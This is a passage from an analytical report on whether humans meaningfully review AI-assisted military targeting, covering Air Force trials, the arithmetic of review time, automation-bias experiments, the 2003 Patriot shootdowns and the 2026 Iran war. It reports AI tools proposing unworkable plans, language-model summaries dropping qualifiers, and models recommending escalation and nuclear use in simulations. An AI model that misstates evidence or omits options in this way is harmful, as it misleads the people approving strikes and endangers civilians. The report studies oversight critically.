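The volume of AI output matters as much as its speed. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Reading all of one tool's solutions, about 300 per problem, in the same hour would leave about 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their answers, so a battle manager could review only the top few, but the software would then have made most of the selection.

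Claude also said that some of the software's plans would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software proposed for a cloudy day. A reviewer would have to check the weather to notice that mistake. Reviewing the software's ten plans for two minutes each would take an officer 20 minutes, longer than the people took to write their three.

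DASH 3 is the trial closest to allied practice, because British and Canadian operators worked alongside Americans. They had an hour for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled navy ship. The widely circulated figures of 97 and 48 per cent, from Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, compare the best of several tools with the typical human result. The Air Force scored the plans itself, and its account doesn't give the number of plans behind either percentage.

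Ohlund volunteered further caveats to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, which the software retained but people forgot under stress. The company behind the best tool also cleaned its data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written instructions into a form its program could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and writing such plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out.

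These conditions favoured the software, but some of them would also exist in war. Staffs meet unfamiliar problems when they are tired, and a program that stores every missile's range helps them. It is less clear how the tools would perform against an enemy who jams the network or plants false data. The simulation couldn't fully handle even the weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The accounts also don't describe any point at which Canada or Britain could have refused a plan.

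No published result isolates the time an approver needs to check a plan. If the best tool's score held up, 3 plans in 100 would be bad. An officer who spent five minutes on each would get an average of one bad plan in nearly three hours of checking, and might well start to skim.

MASH comes closer to measuring the whole job. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that Captain Adam Sochia's crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and a week later completed five or six in that time with the tools. That is about ten minutes per task, which leaves some time for thought. But the figures are one officer's recollection, and his crew had also had a week's practice. The Air Force was still analysing its data and claimed only "initial trends", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). A later DASH trial made the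 work more realistic by changing the rules of engagement partway through, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or errors.

### Smaller staffs and faster targets

The XVIII Airborne Corps' figure of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets during the invasion of Iraq. Newcastle University (2026) described this as the corps cutting a team of 2,000 to 20, but the figure compares two organisations some twenty years apart, and the corps had no team of 2,000 to cut.

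Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave another baseline for 2003. According to an opinion piece published by Rudaw, he said that preparing 1,000 targets then took 50 to 100 analysts six months. That is roughly 6 to 13 working days of an analyst's time per target. Sankar has an interest in making the old process look slow because his company sells the replacement, but his figure also suggests how much human attention a target used to get.

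The corps also had a goal of processing 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which commentators have sometimes treated as an achievement. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* converts this to one decision every 3.6 seconds and takes Admiral Cooper's remark that AI turns hours or days of work into seconds as apparent confirmation that American forces have reached the goal. But Cooper was describing how long certain processes take and gave no hourly rate.

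NATO Allied Command Transformation states that its Next Generation Targeting project will cut "information-to-decision latency", the time between receiving information and deciding what to do about it, by over 50 per cent. It does not publish the current latency, so outsiders will have trouble checking whether the project meets this target. It set the target before the project's tests, which it scheduled for June, September and October 2026.

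A headquarters could halve that time without shortening any review. Suppose a targeting decision now takes two hours, with staff spending 80 minutes moving and reformatting data and 40 minutes reviewing the proposal. Software that removes 60 minutes of data handling would cut the total to one hour and still leave 40 minutes for review. Halving both parts would also cut the total to one hour, but would leave only 20 minutes for review. NATO would have to report review time separately for anyone to distinguish the two cases.

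The project is also supposed to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a list of 1,000, which could greatly help reviewers by leaving them a tenth as many cases to examine. But Allied Command Transformation also wants smaller staffs to validate more targets, and that would use up the time that filtering saves. Filtering errors could also endanger the allies, if the software wrongly drops a launcher, or civilians, if it wrongly leaves their lorries on the list.

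### Do 1,000 strikes a day leave 86 seconds for each?

According to Admiral Cooper, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. A guest commentary from RUSI concludes that the tempo had compressed human deliberation "to the vanishing point". The strikes averaged about one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long anyone had to consider each one.

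Eighty-six seconds is the interval between strikes. It is the time available for each review only if one person reviews every strike, one after another, without a break. Reviews that overlap can take longer, just as planes can land at a busy airport every 90 seconds after flights of several hours because many are in the air at once.

Suppose instead that each proposal gets a 20-minute review. A thousand reviews would take 333 hours. Spread over 24 hours, that work would keep 14 reviewers on shift constantly busy. Nobody can work that way, and proposals arrive in bursts, so a sensible headquarters would plan for reviewers to be busy about 70 per cent of the time, which would require 20 on shift.

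| Proposals a day | Minutes per review | Hours of review | Reviewers constantly busy | Reviewers on shift at 70% load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 83 | 4 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 333 | 14 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 2,000 | 84 | 120 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 42 | 60 |

The six extra reviewers in the second row prevent long waits. If proposals arrive at random and review times vary around 20 minutes, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 17 seconds with 20 reviewers. With 14, the average wait is nearly three hours, because the reviewers are busy 99 per cent of the time and can rarely clear a backlog. A reviewer with a three-hour backlog will feel pressure to hurry, even though the headquarters has enough people for the average workload.

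These numbers depend on the 20-minute assumption and cover only one kind of reviewer. If the damage analyst and the legal adviser each need 20 minutes too, the headquarters needs 20 of each. Staffing three shifts at least triples the total. Still, 60 or even 200 people is not absurd for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day.

It is easier to add analysts than to add people with the authority to approve strikes. If the approval matrix reserves a decision for one commander and he makes all 1,000 himself, he has 86 seconds for each if he works around the clock, and 58 seconds in a 16-hour day. He can delegate, but then the people he delegates to need the knowledge to use that authority, and governments must accept that more junior officers will approve strikes.

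By the same arithmetic, the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour looks much more demanding. Twenty people sharing that load would have 72 seconds for each decision, with no breaks. That is very little time for anyone who has to open a drone video and ask where a second report came from. To give each decision 20 minutes, the corps would need 333 people constantly at work. Many "tactical decisions", such as assigning a drone, may be simpler than approving a strike. But a staff of 20 would find it hard to review strikes seriously at 1,000 an hour.

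The first day in Iran was also exceptional. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense. That averages 342 a day, or enough work for about seven reviewers on shift at 20 minutes per target. In *AI at war in Iran*, Harding (2026) counted 5,500 American strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, conservatively estimated 1,000 targets a day for those early days, but that figure combines the Israeli and American campaigns.

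Reviewers also did not have to see every target for the first time on the day of the strike. Israel's armed forces said, in a statement relayed by Hvylya, that they had worked with the Americans "for thousands of hours" on a bank of targets. If 1,000 fixed targets each got two hours of review over the preceding 50 days, six reviewers working eight-hour days could have done the work with time to spare. They would still have had to check the targets again shortly before the strike, because a building's use can change.

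The number of strikes alone isn't enough to determine whether review was careful or superficial, though people who defend the tempo sometimes write as though it proved review was careful. To find out, an investigator would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each proposal and how many proposals they refused.

### Waiting for five allies

An alliance adds waiting time that a national headquarters does not have. Suppose a strike uses data and forces from five states, each state must consent, and each national review takes 20 minutes on average. If the national representatives review the proposal one after another, the total averages 100 minutes.

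All five could start at once. If each took exactly 20 minutes, they would also finish in 20. Real reviews vary, and the strike has to wait for the last one. Assume that the times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short, a few are very long, and the time an ally has already taken says nothing about how much more it needs. With five reviews under way, the first finishes after 4 minutes on average (20 ÷ 5). Four remain, and the next of them finishes 5 minutes later (20 ÷ 4). The gaps after that are 6.7, 10 and 20 minutes:

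20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 46 minutes.

Reviewing in parallel therefore saves more than half the time, but the allies spend 20 of the 46 minutes waiting for a single state. The review lasts until the slowest ally finishes, and that may be a different ally for each strike. One representative may have to call her capital, while another may be asleep or waiting for a translation.

The problem is worse if one ally is regularly slow. If four allies average 20 minutes and the fifth averages 60, the parallel total rises to about 74 minutes. If NATO then bought software that halved the four quick allies' review times, the total would fall only to 64 minutes. Halving the slow ally's time instead would reduce it to 51. An alliance that wants faster decisions will therefore put most of its pressure on the state that takes longest to review, which may be the one with the least software, the strictest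 law or the best reasons for doubt.

For the same reason, faster planning helps less than the DASH figures suggest. If a plan takes 19 minutes to write and allied consent takes 46, the total is 65 minutes. Cutting the writing to one minute reduces the total to 47 minutes, a saving of only 28 per cent, even though the writing is 19 times as fast. To reach NATO's target of over 50 per cent in this example, allied consent would also have to take less time.

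Parallel review also has a drawback. Representatives who all start together may look at the same summary and miss the same flaw, unless the system shows every query to everyone at once. In sequential review, the fourth representative can read the doubts of the first three. But parallel review can reveal a refusal sooner, and planning staff can then stop or look for another battery.

The model is crude, and some of its assumptions overstate the delay. A hard case tends to slow every ally down, so their times are not independent, and waiting for the last of five adds less delay when their times rise and fall together. Many strikes also need the consent of only one or two states, since a state that lends neither forces nor data usually has no veto. But a referral to a minister could take far longer than is likely under an exponential distribution with an average of 20 minutes.

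### Who sets the deadline?

A delay of 46 minutes would make missile defence impossible, because a short-range missile can land within minutes. The enemy sets that deadline by launching the missile. Amoroso and colleagues call this inherent scarcity of time. If five governments want a say in whether to intercept, they have to agree before the launch what defenders may shoot at and where.

The enemy still sets the deadline when the target is a moving launcher, but the allies can influence it. If such launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average, again with exponentially distributed times, the chance that one is still there is 51 per cent after 20 minutes, 22 per cent after 46 minutes and 4 per cent after 100 minutes. Each extra check therefore makes it more likely that the launcher will leave before the allies can strike, and it may then kill more people. However, if Ally A's drone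 can follow the vehicle, the allies may get another chance to strike after it leaves, so keeping a second drone nearby can allow more time for review.

For a fixed target such as a bridge or a command bunker, the commander's schedule usually determines whether staff have five minutes or five days for review. The commander may have good military reasons to strike many fixed targets at once, for example to destroy air defences before their crews can react. But surprise depends on the hour of the attack, and staff can review the targets for months beforehand without revealing it.

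The case for speed is strongest where an opponent can attack in large numbers. NATO Allied Command Transformation points to drone swarms and missile salvos designed to overwhelm sensors and headquarters, and argues that manual processes cannot keep up when threats change in seconds. An army that always decides too late will lose people it could have protected, even if its decisions are correct. Faster preparation can also support human control, as in the half-hour example, where it gave the approver 18 more minutes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without a loss of analysis.

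Another argument for small, fast staffs, made in War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, is that a smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and emits fewer signals for an enemy to find. The article proposes using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely keeping the part that coordinates it and answers for it. It also warns that a staff with too little expertise and redundancy may fail under the strain of combat. The division between producing and coordinating information seems right for reviewers. AI can replace an analyst whose job is to copy coordinates between systems, but a headquarters should keep the analyst who checks whether two reports came from the same video.

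People who see speed as a choice argue that a fast enemy does not require every decision to be fast. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts think errors become more likely as people get less time to review AI proposals. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that when people and machines work at different paces, the technology may end up driving human decisions, even with tight guardrails. Rudaw's piece says Maven can generate 5,000 proposals a day. The danger is that this capacity creates an expectation that somebody will approve them all. Twenty reviewers at 70 per cent load would have four minutes to review each proposal.

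The location of the headquarters further weakens the claim of necessity. In the war with Iran, people ran the American targeting process from Tampa, Florida, according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*. An office building there can hold another 40 reviewers, if they have been trained, whereas a tent near the front has to stay small and move often.

A shortage of trained reviewers often limits review time, and a commander can't fix it during a war. Hart blamed a shortage of trained staff for part of NATO's slowness over Libya. A headquarters that starts a war with five qualified reviewers on shift can give each of 1,000 daily proposals five minutes. Its commander can approve fewer strikes or accept hasty reviews. If he accepts hasty reviews, he may truthfully say that his staff had no more time. But for fixed targets such as bridges and bunkers,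 the lack of time began with governments that trained too few reviewers, and he made it worse by keeping to 1,000 proposals a day.

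## Do people notice when the AI's summary or proposal is wrong?

Even a headquarters with enough reviewers may miss the software's mistakes. In the launcher example, the officer could spend 20 minutes on the four-sentence summary and never learn that its two sources were the same drone video. How much a review helps depends on what kind of mistake the software has made and whether the reviewer has anything to compare its output with.

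### False statements, omissions and missing options

An AI decision-support system can mislead an approver by stating something false, by leaving something out, or by offering a list of options that lacks the best one. In the launcher example, this could happen as follows:

- A false statement: the summary puts the nearest house 400 metres from the vehicle, while the source puts it at 40. The officer can catch this by opening the source.
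- An omission: Ally A's analyst wrote "launcher, possibly a timber lorry", and the summary mentions only the launcher. Nothing on the screen looks odd, so she would have to read the original without any particular reason to.
- A missing option: the screen ranks three batteries that could fire. It doesn't offer to send a second drone, jam the radio link or leave the vehicle alone. All three entries may be accurate, and she has to think of the alternatives herself.

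A headquarters will also find missing options harder to count than false statements. It can check a statement afterwards, but a missing option, such as waiting, may leave no trace because nobody knows what would have happened if someone had suggested it.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the way such software frames the options can undermine the judgment of the person choosing. CSET cautions commanders that language models can also present falsehoods confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

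Some of the best figures on AI summaries come from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), in which Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models tended to drop the limits on a finding, so a result about the patients in one trial could become a claim about patients in general. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when asked to be accurate. The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people.

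An intelligence report isn't a scientific paper, and newer models may do better. But the missing words, such as "in this trial", qualify a claim, just as "suspected" or "according to one source" do in an intelligence report. NATO Maven's language models also include a version of Llama.

A 2025 benchmark by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested the advice of seven models in 400 crisis scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models' advice also varied by country, often recommending less escalation and intervention to Russia and China than to the United States and Britain. Two allied headquarters could therefore see different options for the same event because they use different models or because their prompts name different countries.

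In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or surrender, although the rules allowed both. The 95 per cent figure is not a forecast of a real crisis, and Payne tested the models as players, not as aides listing options for an officer. Still, a model that never chooses a concession as a player may well rank concessions low, or leave them out, when it writes such a list.

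### When people can check the advice

Most experiments on human checking use a much simpler task than reviewing a strike. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, four of which are now in NATO. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after participants answered, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst recommended an answer, and they could change theirs.

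Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so some of these changes corrected mistakes and the figure isn't an error rate. The study is more useful for showing what made people switch. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Harder images also made people switch more. Participants who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

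The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, so much of this switching may have been sensible. A trained officer's own answer should be right more often, so she should have more to lose by giving it up.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against a guide, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time. The estimate for the public was 18.2 per cent. (The paper also gives figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these appear to count rounds in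 which the advice was right as well.)

This is encouraging, and it weakens Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument that members of the public could stand in for the soldiers who would identify aircraft. The cadets did better by half, and they had also scored 77 per cent during practice, against the public's 52. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training made the difference but say they cannot prove it. The three years between the surveys might also have contributed, since many more people had used AI tools by 2025.

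The cadets also responded to what they were told about testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the description said that the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it said that testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers had randomised both. In a headquarters, the claim about testing would come from the supplier or an accreditation board, and trust based on it would be only as reliable as the claim itself.

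The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean that distrust is a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure may be misleading, because the totals roughly match all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the participant and the AI agreed from the start. The 45 per cent probably includes many rounds in which the participant was already right and had no reason to switch.

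The cadets were volunteers who earned bonus points for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. They had no queue of proposals and no commander waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests of non-commissioned officers and of officers in mid-career or later, the people likely to approve strikes. The survey also didn't test whether participants would notice when the adviser failed to mention something.

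Another study followed 62 cadets for three months while a robot or a human advised them on ethical decisions. According to *Robots in the moral loop*, none of the cadets advised by the robot described following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people who defer to advice seldom describe themselves that way. People are also more likely to distrust moral advice from a robot than a label with a score of 0.9, which looks like a measurement.

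### When they can't, or don't

People did far worse in a pair of experiments that gave them nothing to check the AI's advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to say which symbol it had carried, hear a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

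| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A human-looking robot made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed text. Their own confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, people who kept their answers had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed them.

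Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and that future studies should include military staff. But the task resembles the position of Ally B's representative when Ally A withholds the drone video. She too has an uncertain impression and an AI's opinion, and she cannot look again. It would be natural for her to give way to the AI more often than not, whatever her training.

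People can also miss the AI's errors when they have the evidence in front of them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

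These were professionals doing their own job, and they could see the image on the screen. Experience helped, but the most experienced were still wrong more often than not. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated and its error rate, 12 in 40, was high. The opening run of ten good suggestions is the worrying part for a headquarters, because an officer who has used reliable software for months has seen a much longer run.

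Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between the radiologists' results and the cadets'. A cadet could match a tail to a picture in a guide and be sure. Rating a mammogram takes judgment, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI can easily persuade herself that she has missed something. Checking whether a lorry is within 500 metres of a school is more like the cadets' task, while deciding whether a shape under netting is a launcher is more like the radiologists'.

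Time pressure seems to make matters worse, though the evidence is mixed. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people 2, 5 or 10 seconds to compare two faces before an automated system offered its answer. Participants relied on the system more when they had less time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology images, time pressure did not make people accept wrong AI advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors more severe, because people moved their own estimates further towards the AI's. Overall, though, time pressure harmed their performance less when they had the AI's help.

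None of these experiments tested people checking a long list in combat. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that a pilot who quickly receives a list of targets from a drone might overlook the one civilian aircraft on it. Research on visual search supports this prediction. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. In both the aircraft and the drone experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. An officer whose software is usually right has less reason to stay alert, so she might miss more errors than the participants in those two experiments did.

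### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Coalition soldiers have already killed allies by trusting a machine's identification. They were crews of Patriot, an air-defence system outside the main subject here, but they had the same role as someone who approves an AI's proposal. The computer classified an object, and the crew decided whether to fire.

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot crew shot down an RAF Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) records that the crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic query to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide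 whether to fire.

The crew had a few possible checks, and most of them weren't available that night.

- They could have waited. The computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.
- They could have asked someone with a wider view. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
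- They could have queried the aircraft with a simpler code, Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. Nobody had loaded the codes. The encrypted query worked, but the Tornado's equipment for answering it had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show.
- They could have asked whether Iraq had a missile that flew like this. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the crew's training had dealt with generic threats rather than with Iraq's weapons or with false alarms.

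The crew had the power to refuse, which is one of the five conditions for meaningful control. But they had little time or information, and their training discouraged them from refusing, so having a person in the loop added very little.

The two allies described the causes differently. The American investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's equipment. It found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The RAF's board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery and its rules, training or procedures. The accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the American one might conclude that the aircraft were all that needed fixing.

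Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Investigators found that soldiers had also violated launch procedures. In their public summary, they didn't say which procedures, how long the crews had or why both batteries made the same mistake. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings, according to a Washington Post report archived by the AI Incident Database.

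The second battery's agreement may have been weak confirmation, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and computer. If the same broad criteria misled both, the second identification added almost nothing. The published summary does not show whether this happened.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) later found that the Patriot system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also criticised poor identification equipment and the inability to combine the Patriot's data with that of other sensors. Even so, it called the Patriot a substantial success. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. If so, two of the eleven objects they brought down were friendly jets. A Patriot also tracked a third friendly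 jet, whose pilot bombed the radar.

A shared picture might have saved the Tornado, because it could have shown the battery's crew that friendly aircraft were returning to Kuwait. This is a strong argument for the networks NATO is building. The benefit would have come from observations the battery did not already have, so another screen showing the battery's own label for the aircraft would not have helped.

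### How many errors get past two allies?

If software makes 1,000 proposals and 5 per cent are wrong, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the 50 bad ones let 10 through, while reviewers who catch 40 per cent let 30 through. The lower rate is plausible, given that the most experienced radiologists got 45.5 per cent of cases right when the AI was wrong, and the least experienced got 19.8 per cent.

If a second ally's equally good reviewers catch 80 per cent of what the first ally missed, only 2 of the 10 get through. But if both allies read the same flawed summary, the number that get through may stay near 10.

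In practice, only some misses will have a shared cause. The table assumes that the second ally catches none of those errors and catches the others at its usual rate.

| Share of the first ally's misses with a shared cause | Bad proposals left if each ally catches 80% | Bad proposals left if each ally catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 18 |
| Half | 6 | 24 |
| All | 10 | 30 |

Adding a second review also blocks more sound proposals. If each ally wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the 950 sound proposals, one review blocks about 48 of them and two independent reviews block about 93. Some of the blocked proposals would concern real launchers, which would then fire.

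More accurate software may not reduce the number of errors that get through, because people may check its output less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose the software's error rate falls from 5 to 3 per cent, but reviewers who used to catch 80 per cent of the errors now catch 40. The number of bad proposals that get through rises from 10 to 18 in every 1,000. With reviewers catching only 40 per cent, the error rate would have to fall below about 1.7 per cent for fewer bad proposals to get through than before.

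Giving each nation its own software would only partly restore the cross-checks that a shared record weakens, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

Agreement also makes people more confident, even when it carries no information. When the robot, which answered at random, agreed with Holbrook and colleagues' participants, those who kept their answers became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. In an allied headquarters, Ally B's representative may see a label that matches her own impression, and then a note that Ally A has already approved. She'll become more confident each time, even if the label, her impression and Ally A's approval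 are all based on the same video.

Staff may also be tempted to leave the checking to others. Ally B's staff may assume that Ally A has examined its own video, while Ally A's staff assume that the headquarters will check it before anyone fires. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they can result in nobody checking the video.

### Would people do better without the software?

Defenders of decision support answer that unaided people also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. The passengers would have survived if the crew had trusted the machine, the opposite of the Tornado case, where distrust would have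 saved lives. Many of the plans that people wrote unaided in the DASH trials were also invalid.

This is a fair reply to anyone who compares AI with a perfect officer, but it doesn't show that AI helps an ordinary one. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* compares people looking for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their detection or classification when they were alert. It may have helped against fatigue, since detection with the software did not get worse as they tired. But tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms.

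Defenders of the software may also be citing the error rate while critics cite the number of mistakes. Suppose that staff without AI make 100 proposals, of which 10 are wrong, and reviewers catch 8 of those. They approve 92 strikes, of which 2 are mistakes, or about 2 per cent. With software, the same headquarters makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong, and approves 960 strikes, of which 10 are mistakes, or about 1 per cent. The error rate has roughly halved, but there are five times as many mistaken strikes. Which figure matters more depends on whether the 868 additional strikes were necessary, and experiments on reviewers can't settle that.

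An experiment could test whether the software improves each decision. Serving officers from several allied states would work through the same invented conflict, in which the organisers know the truth about every vehicle. One group would use the raw reports and video without AI. A second would get AI proposals and full access to the sources, and a third would get the same proposals with only the AI's summary. Each group would have the same number of people and the same amount of time. The organisers should plant errors in the AI's output, including omissions and lists of proposals that lack the best option. They would count wrong strikes and missed launchers in each group, and would also score the AI's proposals without any human review.

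Such a trial need not be very large. By the usual statistical standards, telling a catch rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 takes about 80 bad proposals in each group. If only 5 per cent of proposals are bad, so that officers don't come to expect them, each group would have to review 1,600. At 20 minutes each, that is about 533 hours of work, or 27 hours for each of 20 officers. Each officer's answers would resemble one another, so a cautious organiser would want more people. Three groups of 20 would still be fewer people than trained on NATO Maven in Norway in August 2025.

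## What have recent wars shown about human review of AI-assisted targeting?

Until someone runs such a trial, evidence about serving officers has to come from wars. This evidence is weaker because outsiders rarely see records of the reviews.

The main recent case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon reported totals of more than 1,000 targets on the first day and 13,000 in 38 days. These are counts of targets rather than of approvals or weapons fired, and outsiders have little to check them against. The Pentagon described the war mainly through such totals, and its leaders stopped holding press conferences after early May, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report relaying The Atlantic.

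### What commanders said about AI

Admiral Cooper, whose Central Command ran the American campaign against Iran, said in March that people always make the final decision to shoot. He named no AI systems, but DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) cites reports that American forces were using Maven and Anthropic's Claude. In April he told a Pentagon briefing, "Humans are always in the loop in this process," as quoted in IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

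That may well be true, but the war's worst known mistake, the targeting of the school in Minab, went through the normal stages of human review.

Less is known about how the two attacking states worked together. Israel's armed forces described a joint bank of targets, which suggests that the two states shared a good deal of intelligence before the war. It does not show that they shared a network, because officers can build a common list by exchanging files. It is also unclear from the Israeli statement whether either state could veto the other's targets.

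### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave higher figures. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although Cooper told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026).

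The fullest account comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other outlets credit the same findings to Bloomberg, so several newspaper reports about the investigation go back to one set of interviews. The satellite images described by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore (2026), in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, are separate evidence, and they fit what the officials said. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

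- 2013: The school building and a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force, stand in one compound.
- 2016: A fence divides them, and the school has its own entrance.
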